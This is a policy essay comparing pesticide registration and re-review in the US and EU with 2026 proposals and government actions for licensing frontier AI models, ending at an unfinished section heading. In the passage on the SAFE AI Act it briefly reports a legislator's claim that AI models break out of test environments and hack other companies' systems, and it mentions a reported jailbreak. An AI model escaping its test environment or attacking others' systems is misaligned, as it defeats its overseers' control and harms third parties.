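# Pesticide Approval and Re-review as a Model for Licensing Advanced AI

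## How pesticides are licensed

A pesticide is a substance used to kill, repel or control pests such as insects, weeds, fungi and rats. In the United States and the European Union, nobody may sell a pesticide until a regulator has approved it. The company that wants to sell it supplies most of the evidence, and the regulator reviews the product again years later. The US regulator is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which works under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 (FIFRA). In the EU, the main law is Regulation 1107/2009, which divides the work between the European Commission and national governments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Law* (2012), about 18,000 pesticide products were in use in the United States, about 5,800 of them for food production.

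Some proposals for governing advanced AI would likewise require developers to get a government's permission before releasing a model, or even before training it. Pesticides are an instructive precedent for such a rule. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (Fisher, Winik and colleagues, 1994) describes the paradox at the root of the field that manufacturers intend pesticides to be toxic and also design them for release into the environment. Much pollution law deals with unwanted leaks and waste, but farmers spray pesticides on purpose because they are useful, and the spray reaches rivers, as well as neighbours and diners who had no part in the choice. AI developers also release their products on purpose into surroundings that everyone shares. In both industries, the seller produces much of the safety evidence, and products may cause latent harm,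 which becomes visible only after they have been in use for some time or on a large scale.

### Approval and its neighbours

Approval is a regulator's permission to sell a product, without which selling it is illegal. US pesticide law calls this registration. With limited exceptions, the U.S. Code bars anyone from distributing or selling an unregistered pesticide. One way to recognise an approval rule is that the product stays off the market if the regulator does nothing.

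Under a notification system, by contrast, a company may go ahead unless the regulator objects. FIFRA does not allow this for new pesticides, but it does for some label changes. For example, a company that wants to add information unrelated to killing germs to the label of a registered antimicrobial product, such as a disinfectant, must write to EPA at least 60 days before selling the relabelled product. If EPA does not object within 30 days, the company may go ahead.

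EPA classifies some of the more dangerous pesticides as "restricted use", which means that only a trained and certified applicator, or someone working under one, may apply them. This certification covers the applicator, and EPA must still approve the chemical separately.

Liability applies after an injury, when someone harmed by a product sues and a court decides on compensation. When Congress introduced registration in 1947, it was concerned about the weakness of relying on sanctions after the event. *Pesticide Problems, Part I* (Hockenberry, Endres and Coppess, 2026) recounts a House committee's complaint that farmers often suffered serious damage before the government even knew a product existed. Legislators meant registration to prevent some of that damage, not to replace the injured person's claim for negligence, trespass or nuisance.

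### Substance, product, label and residue

The active substance, which US law calls the active ingredient, is the chemical in a pesticide that kills or controls the pest. The product is what the farmer buys. It contains the active substance mixed with other ingredients, for instance to help it dissolve or stick to leaves. Glyphosate is an active substance and Roundup is a product.

A regulator has to decide whether to assess a pesticide's active ingredient or the whole product. In *When similar chemicals meet different rules*, Cook, Scheringer and Lieberherr (2026) compare the environmental side of licensing in the EU and the United States. They point out that assessing an active ingredient once saves repeating the work for every product that contains it. But this can miss the effects of the mixture, and some studies have found whole formulations more toxic than the active ingredient alone.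 In the EU, the Commission approves active ingredients and member states then authorise the products. In the United States, the EPA registers each product, though its environmental assessment still centres on the active ingredient.

EPA approves a pesticide only for particular uses. It might register a product against mites on green beans and as a seed treatment for cotton, and for nothing else. The label lists those uses along with doses, precautions and restrictions. The U.S. Code makes it unlawful to use a pesticide "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling", so the label is legally binding, much like the terms of a permit.

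A pesticide label can be demanding. In *Pesticide Problems, Part 2*, Hockenberry, Coppess and Endres (2026) examined three recent labels for the weedkiller dicamba, which appear to run to more than 30 or 40 pages. A farmer may spray only when the wind is between 3 and 10 miles per hour, the temperature is no higher than 95 degrees Fahrenheit, and no rain is expected within 48 hours. They doubt that a growing season offers many such hours, and they argue that regulating through the label shifts responsibility from the manufacturer to the farmer, who breaks the law if the weather changes during spraying.

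Complaints about relying on labels predate the 1972 rewrite of FIFRA. EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, told senators that definite control over particular uses would be better than acting only through labels, and a witness from the Audubon Society, a conservation group, said that many people did not bother to read them. Congress responded mainly by making misuse an offence and reserving the most dangerous products for certified users. This gave the label legal force but did less to get people to read it, a problem that has probably grown as labels have become longer.

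Even a farmer who follows every instruction may leave traces of pesticide on the crop. A residue limit, called a tolerance in the US, is the highest concentration the law allows on a given food. In the US, food that exceeds the limit, or that carries a pesticide for which no limit exists, may not enter interstate commerce. EPA may not register a pesticide for use on a food crop until it has set a limit or granted an exemption. The EU sets its limits under a separate law, Regulation 396/2005.

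### How the American test changed, 1910 to 1996

The first federal pesticide law, the Insecticide Act of 1910, was meant to prevent fraud. Some manufacturers were selling insecticides that were too weak to work, or so strong that they ruined the crop. When a congressman asked at the hearing whether the poisons might hurt birds, the bill's chief advocate dismissed the idea and the discussion returned to purity.

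FIFRA replaced that act in 1947. It required sellers to register pesticides with the Department of Agriculture before shipping them across state lines, and to print warnings on the label where needed. But the department could not refuse an application. According to Fisher and colleagues, a company whose product the department said broke the rules could still obtain a "registration under protest" and sell it. Under the definitions above, this was closer to notification than to approval. Congress did not give the department the power to refuse or cancel a registration until 1964.

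From 1954, if a pesticide would leave residues on a raw crop, the manufacturer had to show the Food and Drug Administration that the residues posed no threat to public health before it could register the product. This put the burden of proof for residues in food on the seller a decade before the Department of Agriculture had any power to refuse a product.

The wider change came largely because of DDT, an insecticide whose wartime success had started a boom in synthetic pesticides. In 1952 a House committee reported that DDT was accumulating in the body tissue of the general population. Nobody had reported deaths from it, and the committee had too little data to say whether the build-up was dangerous. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) made pesticides a public issue. After a federal report in 1969, the Nixon administration announced a two-year phase-out of DDT, and in 1970 the new EPA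 took over pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture.

Congress then rewrote FIFRA in 1972. EPA could now register a pesticide only if it would do its job without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The U.S. Code defines the environment to include people, and EPA must weigh the "economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of using the pesticide when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. A product that does some harm can therefore pass if it does enough good. EPA must also consider the effects of using the product under "widespread and commonly recognized practice", so it cannot simply assume ideal use. Applicants do not have to show that anyone needs the product, because EPA may not refuse it on the grounds that farmers could manage without it. EPA also may not favour one of two products that both pass.

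The next large change also concerned food. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 required residue limits to ensure a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from combined exposure through food, drinking water and household products, including exposure to other pesticides with the same toxic effect. It also required special protection for children. The Act does not put a number on "reasonable certainty", but according to the Congressional Research Service, the House committee behind the bill described the numbers it expected EPA to use. For a chemical that is harmless below some dose, EPA would take the highest dose that had no effect on animals in a study and divide it by 100. If rats showed no effect at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, acceptable human exposure would be at most 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 3 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram adult. For a carcinogen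 with no known safe dose, the added lifetime risk should be no more than about one in a million.

EPA can give benefits almost no weight in this calculation. It can keep an existing limit above the safe level only in narrow cases, such as to avoid a significant disruption of the food supply. The 1996 standard was stricter for most residues, but it was looser in one respect because Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision that banned cancer-causing additives from processed food at any dose.

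Since 1996, EPA has applied two tests to the same chemical. It can weigh the risk to farmworkers against the value of the crop, but it must be reasonably certain that the chemical will not harm people who eat the crop.

### The European test

Article 4 of Regulation 1107/2009 requires the applicant to show that a pesticide, under realistic conditions of use, has no harmful effect on human health and no unacceptable effect on the environment. Certain hazardous properties, known as cut-off criteria, bar a substance from approval, with narrow exceptions.

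The EU's "unacceptable" and the US's "unreasonable" both leave room for judgement, but the two laws differ in whether a regulator may weigh benefits against environmental harm. EPA can consider the value of the harvest. Under EU pesticide law, a bad environmental result is enough to reject an application whatever the product's benefits. Cook and colleagues, who also examined the licensing of human and veterinary medicines, found no other regime in their comparison where this was the case.

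They rank the EU pesticide rules as the strictest of the set on paper. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis, which found that 45 percent of insecticide concentrations measured in the EU between 1972 and 2012 exceeded the level that regulators considered acceptable. Nearly all of that period came before the present regulation took effect in 2011, so the figure is weak evidence about how the current test performs. It is better evidence that an approval can rest on exposure predictions that are too low, or on instructions that users do not follow.

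### One product in both systems

Suppose a company invents a weedkiller for wheat with a new active substance, and wins its first approval in the United States and the EU in 2030. Under the U.S. Code, the company needs a federal registration for the product. In the EU, it needs two decisions, one on the substance and one on the product.

| Stage | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Application, before 2030 | The company sends EPA the formula, the proposed label and its test results, and petitions for a residue limit on wheat. | The company sends its dossier, the file of studies on the substance, to one member state, which drafts an assessment. |
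| Comment | EPA publishes a notice of the application. Anyone may comment for 30 days. | The European Food Safety Authority publishes the draft, usually for 60 days of comment, and then its own conclusions. |
| Decision, 2030 | EPA sets the residue limit and registers the product. Had it found the application wanting, it would have given reasons and allowed 30 days for corrections. | The Commission approves the substance for ten years. |
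| Entry to the market | States may add restrictions, and some, such as California, require their own registration. | The company applies for authorisation of the product, and each country decides whether to allow it. |
| On sale | The company must report new evidence of harm to EPA. | The company must report new evidence of harm to the authorities. |
| 2040 | The registration continues. | The first approval runs out. The Commission may renew it for up to 15 years. |
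| 2045 | EPA's first 15-year review falls due. | The renewed approval is still running. |
| 2055 | The registration continues, with the next review due by 2060. | A full 15-year renewal runs out, and the company needs another. |

In the United States, EPA can conditionally approve a pesticide for sale while some data are still missing, if the company has not had time to finish a newly required study. EPA must first find that using the pesticide in the meantime will cause no unreasonable adverse effects and is in the public interest.

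Delay before the first sale keeps the weedkiller off both markets, but the two systems differ when the regulator is late with a re-review. The EU approval expires unless the Commission extends it, which it can do when the review overruns for reasons outside the company's control. The US registration has no such expiry date, so the product stays on sale until EPA acts to cancel it.

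## AI licensing from the first proposals to December 2026

No US federal law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. In the summer of 2026, however, the government imposed restrictions that led Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to take two models offline. Later that summer, it asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to hold back another model, and OpenAI did so until officials cleared it. Members of Congress have since written three bills that would give the government statutory power to decide when the public can use a model. One would create licensing in the strict sense, under which a developer could not release an advanced model without approval.

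All of this concerns frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model leaves this class when enough rivals overtake it, whereas a weedkiller remains a pesticide however many better ones appear. A licensing office for frontier models would therefore spend most of its time on the newest and least familiar products.

### First proposals, 2023 and 2024

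AI licensing became a live proposal in Washington in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that an agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of several AI companies, called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and some means of enforcement. One option for enforcement was to require a licence to train or deploy frontier models. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law that would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent licensing body.

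Congress did not act on any of this. In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, examined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a possible model in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. It attributed much of the agency's power to its control over market entry, which gives companies a reason to produce evidence they might otherwise never gather. By then the politics were changing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the federal government came to worry about overregulation and oppose state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Donald Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and repealed it once in office.

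### How the government came to clear models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. On June 2 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which called for a voluntary framework covering the most capable models. A participating developer would work with officials to determine whether a model under development fell within the framework. It would then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. The partners would get the model early partly so that they could strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The public could wait a good deal longer than 30 days, because that period runs before the partners' access.

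Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic disabled all access late that Friday. The government had barred access only by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, but Anthropic found that too complex to enforce while keeping the models running for everyone else.

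The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, so outsiders know its grounds largely from Anthropic and the press. Anthropic suggested that the directive might rest on a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. According to a commentary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, another private organisation had made claims about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said that officials had helped test the model and assured the company it was safe, and that the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence. The company negotiated privately to have the controls lifted. Fable returned after some weeks with new guardrails that limit what it can do and more often pass requests to a weaker model.

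The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company previewed on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was doing this at the government's request, and Altman told followers it was "bad news" because the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. Twelve days later, on July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

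In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but declined to make it public. Both of the summer's interventions had therefore taken place before the framework was complete. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, returned to the order in October. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for strengthening the order so that the country accepts AI outputs on verifiable evidence rather than on trust in institutions.

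On September 29 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general, so the name doesn't indicate how capable a model is. The accord's deadlines were set in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

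### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration says it does not license AI. A clause in the June order bars anyone from reading the order as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In the administration's view, companies share their models with the government by agreement, and the export controls were a separate use of national security powers.

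Critics who agree on little else reject that account. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. It argues that the steps together amount to one, because the administration now sets the standards that models must meet, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public may have them. It also says that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could regard a White House request as optional.

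The Center worries most about favouritism. With no public rules, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also clear a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a competitor's. The Center offers these as hypotheticals and has no evidence that either has happened. It points out that the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which makes it harder to see the June directive as a purely technical judgement. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

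The Cato Institute opposes licensing of any kind. It expects an "FDA for AI" to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates and to punish firms that politicians dislike. But it considers the White House's process worse than a formal licensing system, because that process has almost none of the FDA's protections. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to particular risks, give public reasons and allow appeals.

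Anthropic says it had cooperated with officials and that they had tested the model with it, yet both think tanks treat the Fable episode as a warning to companies that refuse to cooperate. If that is right, developers learned from the episode that taking part in testing would not protect them from a later ban. That lesson may be worse for a voluntary scheme, because it gives developers less reason to volunteer.

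In pesticide law, the test of an approval rule is whether a product stays off the market if the regulator does nothing. The June order as written fails this test, because developers may launch whenever they like and even the early access is optional. The export controls also fail, because they applied to models the public was already using. Only the launch of GPT-5.6 fits, because OpenAI had the model ready but waited for an official decision and launched when it came, although an earlier launch would have been legal. One launch is thin evidence of a system, but companies needed few examples to see what the government could do.

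In 2026 the US government could keep an AI model off the market but had no registration system. It gave no public notice of applications and held no comment period, and a company it turned down had no right to written reasons or to time for corrections. Pesticide registration today includes all of these. Early American pesticide law, by contrast, set up a registration system but gave the government no power to refuse a registration.

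Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set by statute, according to its statement quoted in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), from the site Defensemirror.com. Cato and the Center for American Progress also want Congress to legislate, though Cato would limit the law to significant risks. The Center would let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

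### Three bills in Congress

Senators from both parties were already negotiating an AI bill. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by September 29, the day of the White House accord. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that the senators would even manage to introduce a bill before the November election.

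Three other bills go further. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In the same week Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

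| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must pass | Government approval before release | Government tests and safety standards, before release or internal use | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
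| Who can block | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | The government |

MONITOR is the closest of the three to pesticide registration. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay off the market, and Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. It would let the government block a model without setting federal standards for developers to meet, so developers would know less in advance about what might lead to a refusal. SAFE has standards and tests, but how much it resembled approval would depend on whether a company had to wait for late tests to finish before launching. If it did, a short-staffed regulator could hold up a launch as surely as under MONITOR.

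SAFE differs most from pesticide law in who does the testing. EPA reads studies that the manufacturer supplies, whereas under SAFE government staff would work inside AI companies and run the tests. The regulator would depend less on what companies chose to show it, but the government would have to recruit and keep people able to test the most advanced models. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to outside organisations.

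SAFE would also bring in the regulator earlier, by requiring tests before internal use as well as before release. Pesticide registration governs distribution and sale, and a release licence for AI would likewise apply when a model reaches customers. But a developer can use a model internally long before that, and a model connected to the internet can do damage even then. In the statement that accompanied the bill's outline in November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A licence that applied only at release could come too late to prevent such an incident.

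The draft would also regulate how companies develop models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources that go into them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would develop their successors without people. Pesticide registration has no counterpart, since EPA decides whether a chemical may be sold but does not limit how quickly a manufacturer develops new ones.

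Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills and its timetable its biggest problem, though they give no start date for the other two. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. A SAFE Act signed in March 2027 would take full effect in September 2028. By comparison, only about eight months passed between the announcement of Mythos and the three bills. During the wait, the government would have a statutory power to stop models but few of the standards and tests meant to guide its use. That is not far from the position in the summer of 2026, except that Congress would have granted the power openly. The sponsors say the emergency authority is targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and their November outline promised due process.

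A statute that put the new regulator in the Commerce Department would not by itself remove the favouritism that the critics fear, because Commerce imposed the June export controls and its secretary answers to the president. Published standards and a right to go to court would do more to prevent it. Commerce also exists to promote American business, much as the Department of Agriculture, which registered pesticides before EPA did, existed to promote farming.

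None of the three bills is likely to become law in its present form. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. SAFE is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-led the first version of FRONTIER, has not signed on to the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

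Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Under such a rule, a model goes on sale unless the government proves its case, which is the reverse of an approval system. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

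### Rules in the states, the EU and China

CSIS finds signs of a consensus that frontier developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test for serious dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Three American states now have laws of this kind. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, covers the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, a large developer must publish its framework and follow it, and must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A developer that has published its documents may release a model without waiting for anyone to approve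 them.

The European Union regulates general-purpose AI less strictly than pesticides, which need official approval before they can be sold. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, including evaluating safety, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. They must tell the European Commission within two weeks once a model falls into this group, but they do not need permission to release it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and, if necessary, require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

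China comes closest to a standing approval system, although formally it requires only a filing. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, officials examine the service before accepting the filing, and companies wait for that acceptance. By the end of 2024, the agency had accepted filings for 302 services. The assessment mostly covers the content of a model's answers, including on politics. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, companies are to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and sample the model's answers, at least 90 percent of which must be acceptable. The rules do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China,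 so a laboratory can train a frontier model and use it internally without filing.

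## What a seller must show before sale

Cook and colleagues found that US and EU law both put the burden of proof on the company applying for a pesticide licence. This means the company doesn't get the licence if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. Under both US and EU law, the regulator can also reject a pesticide because its environmental assessment is incomplete or badly done, even if nothing in the assessment points to harm.

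Pesticide law sets data requirements, which list the studies an application must contain. Without them, a company told only to show that its product was safe could submit whichever studies it happened to have, and an unfriendly regulator could keep asking for more.

A list also needs a penalty for omitting what it requires, as the EU's experience with human medicines suggests. A company that wants to sell a medicine there must submit an environmental assessment, but regulators cannot refuse the medicine for lack of one. Cook and colleagues cite research on 113 applications in Germany between 2018 and 2020 that should have included an assessment. In 49 percent of them, regulators authorised the medicine without having the assessment.

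### The studies on the American list

The US list of tests is in Part 158 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online as eCFR's *Data Requirements for Pesticides*. It divides pesticide uses into twelve kinds, such as food crops, forestry and indoor use, and marks each test as required, conditionally required or not required for each kind. These are the main entries for an insecticide that farmers will spray on a food crop:

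| Type of study | For every such product | Only on a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Acute toxicity | Single doses by mouth and on the skin, eye and skin irritation, nerve effects in rats | Inhalation, if people could breathe the product in; delayed nerve damage in hens, for organophosphates and similar chemicals |
| Repeated doses | 90 days of feeding in a rodent and a non-rodent, usually a dog | A one-year dog study, if the chemical builds up in the body |
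| Chronic toxicity and cancer | Two years in rats, 18 months in mice | A combined study of chronic and nerve effects |
| Reproduction | Birth defects in rats and rabbits, fertility over two generations | Effects on the developing brain |
| Environmental fate | Breakdown in water, soil and sunlight, movement through soil, disappearance from a real field | Evaporation, groundwater monitoring |
| Wildlife | Birds, fish, aquatic invertebrates, contact toxicity to honeybees | Field trials on wildlife and bee colonies |
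| Residues | Trials on the crop, breakdown in plants, a method of measuring residues | Residues in processed food, meat, milk and eggs |

EPA notes that 90-day tests cannot detect harms that take a long time to develop, such as cancer, so the cancer studies cover most of the animals' lives. Companies run the acute tests on both the active ingredient and the finished product, but they run the long-term feeding, cancer and reproduction studies on the active ingredient alone. The list therefore does not routinely require tests of years of exposure to the finished product.

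Many of the conditional tests depend on the results of cheaper ones. For honeybees, the company first measures the dose that kills half the bees on contact. If that dose is below 11 micrograms per bee, and bees are likely to be exposed to the pesticide, the company must also test residues on leaves. EPA requires a field trial if other data suggest harm to colonies, if residues stay toxic for a long time, or if studies of other insects and their relatives suggest chronic, reproductive or behavioural effects. Testing in steps saves money and animals, but if the cheaper tests and outside research both miss a harm, the company may never have to run a fuller test.

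EPA can change the list of required studies for a particular product. It waives a test that would be impossible to carry out or would not help it judge the product, if the company explains why in a written request. It can also demand other studies, and it warns applicants that the standard set may not be enough. The company must say in a signed statement if tumours become more common as the dose rises, or if a study finds harm at a lower dose than EPA had been relying on.

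For most farm pesticides, EPA does not ask to see evidence that the product works, which is surprising under a law that weighs benefits against risks. Companies must still test whether it works, but they have to submit the results only if the product claims to control a threat to human health, such as germs or disease-carrying rats. EPA presumably expects farmers to stop buying products that fail. In the EU, by contrast, *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance glyphosate* (Álvarez, Arena and colleagues, 2023) covered evidence that the weedkiller killed weeds as well as evidence on safety.

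Most of the tests on the list are guideline studies, which laboratories run to a fixed protocol that regulators accept. EPA publishes its own guidelines and also accepts protocols from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, as long as the study meets EPA's sometimes stricter standards on matters such as length and species. A company may use another suitable method. If a study followed a protocol that EPA recommended at the time, EPA will not reject it merely because the agency now prefers a different protocol. Companies therefore know in advance what will count, and regulators can compare one chemical with another.

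The drawback of a list is that it goes out of date. When EPA updated its data requirements for conventional pesticides, it acknowledged that it had been imposing some of them case by case since 1984 without writing them into the rules (*Pesticides data requirements for conventional chemicals*, 2007). For up to 23 years, then, applicants could not learn everything EPA required by reading the regulations.

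### The European list

The EU lists its data requirements for active substances in Regulation 283/2013 and for products in Regulation 284/2013. These overlap heavily with Part 158 but require more in some areas. The standard tests for bees include longer exposure of adults and tests on larvae, and applicants must also test effects on earthworms and other soil life. They must also search the previous ten years of scientific literature. Álvarez and colleagues found that the companies seeking renewal for glyphosate had wrongly screened out several papers on wildlife during that search. Reviewers added the relevant ones back.

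Even under a strict list, some gaps do not block approval. The same review found that nobody had properly followed up signs that one impurity in glyphosate might damage chromosomes. The reviewers also lacked long-term toxicity data for one of the other ingredients in the product. They could not finish assessing residues in food, though they did not expect exposure to exceed the safe level. They classed none of this as a critical concern, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years in late 2023. In practice, the seller bears the burden of proof only for gaps that the regulator considers serious.

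### From a dose in animals to a limit for people

Much of the animal testing serves to find one number. The NOAEL, or no observed adverse effect level, is the highest dose in a study at which the researchers saw no harmful effect. Regulators usually take the lowest relevant NOAEL and divide it:

acceptable daily dose = NOAEL ÷ (10 for species × 10 for individuals × children's factor)

Suppose the NOAEL is 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Regulators divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, which leaves 10, and by ten again because some people may be more sensitive than others, which leaves 1. The EU stops there and calls the result the acceptable daily intake. In the United States, the Food Quality Protection Act adds another factor of ten to protect infants and children, which would leave 0.1. EPA may use a smaller factor, or none, if it has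 reliable data showing that children would still be safe. It calls its result the reference dose.

EPA uses a NOAEL of 100 for glyphosate. Regulators have calculated a limit for this chemical several times, with different results.

| Assessment | Deciding study | NOAEL (mg/kg a day) | Divided by | Daily limit (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1990 | Rats over three generations | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
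| EU, 2015 | Pregnant rabbits | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| EPA, 2017 | Pregnant rabbits | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| EU, 2023 | Dogs, 90 days | 53 | 100 | 0.53, rounded to 0.5 |

The sources confirm both current limits. ATSDR (2020), a US federal health agency, lists the rabbit NOAEL of 100 from EPA's 2017 assessment and derives a limit of 1 from it, though for short-term exposure. EPA uses the same NOAEL for lifelong exposure and decided that glyphosate did not need the children's factor. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* sets out the EU's 2015 calculation, and the toxicologist Felsot (2022) gives the same final limits, 1 for the United States and 0.5 for the EU. According to *Overview of human health effects related to glyphosate exposure*, a United Nations agency set the same limit as the American one in 2004, and a joint UN meeting reconfirmed it in 2016.

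The EU kept its limit in 2023 but based it on a different study. Álvarez and colleagues reconsidered the reliability of the rabbit study behind the old figure and relied instead on a dog study, which happened to give almost the same figure. The limit for a single day's exposure, which had also been based on the rabbit study, tripled from 0.5 to 1.5.

EPA's limit has changed much more. Its 1990 limit was based on kidney changes in the male pups of rats given 30 milligrams per kilogram a day. EPA later dismissed the finding as a fluke because rats in another study showed no such changes at far higher doses. Once EPA had set the first study aside, the lowest relevant no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) was much higher, and today's limit is ten times the old one.

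Part of the disagreement comes from how laboratories choose their doses. A NOAEL can only be a dose that somebody tested. In the EU's dog study, the animals showed no harm at 53 milligrams and some harm at 252, so the real threshold could be anywhere between those doses. In the two-year rat study that supports the limit, the corresponding doses were 59 and 595. If the laboratory had also given dogs 150 milligrams and seen no harm, that study alone would have supported a limit of 1.5.

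A twofold difference between regulators is small next to the uncertainty in the method. EPA's database entry, *Glyphosate (CASRN 1071-83-6)* (1987), describes a reference dose as an estimate with "uncertainty spanning perhaps an order of magnitude", or a factor of about ten. The US and EU limits are both defensible readings of the animal data, and neither marks the dose at which harm begins.

The children's factor can matter more than the choice of study. The American limit allows a 60-kilogram adult 60 milligrams of glyphosate a day, and the European limit allows 30. US law allows up to 30 milligrams of residue per kilogram of oats, so someone who ate 200 grams a day at that level would take in 6 milligrams. That is a tenth of the American daily limit, but it would be the entire limit if EPA had kept the children's factor.

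EPA uses computer models to estimate how much pesticide people take in from all sources combined. In Genetic Literacy Project's *More than 12,500 pesticides need assessment or re-evaluation*, the entomologist Jeff Gore writes that these models often greatly overestimate exposure, which adds a further margin of safety. This is plausible for food, since few people eat only crops that carry the legal maximum. It is less plausible for streams and rivers, because insecticides in European waters often exceeded the levels regulators had considered acceptable.

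The American limit may change again. EPA (2019) reviewed the public comments on its glyphosate assessment and made no substantive changes. But Neeley (2026) reported in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* that EPA expects to finish an updated assessment early in 2027 and is working with the health department to gather more information for it.

### Selling before the data are complete

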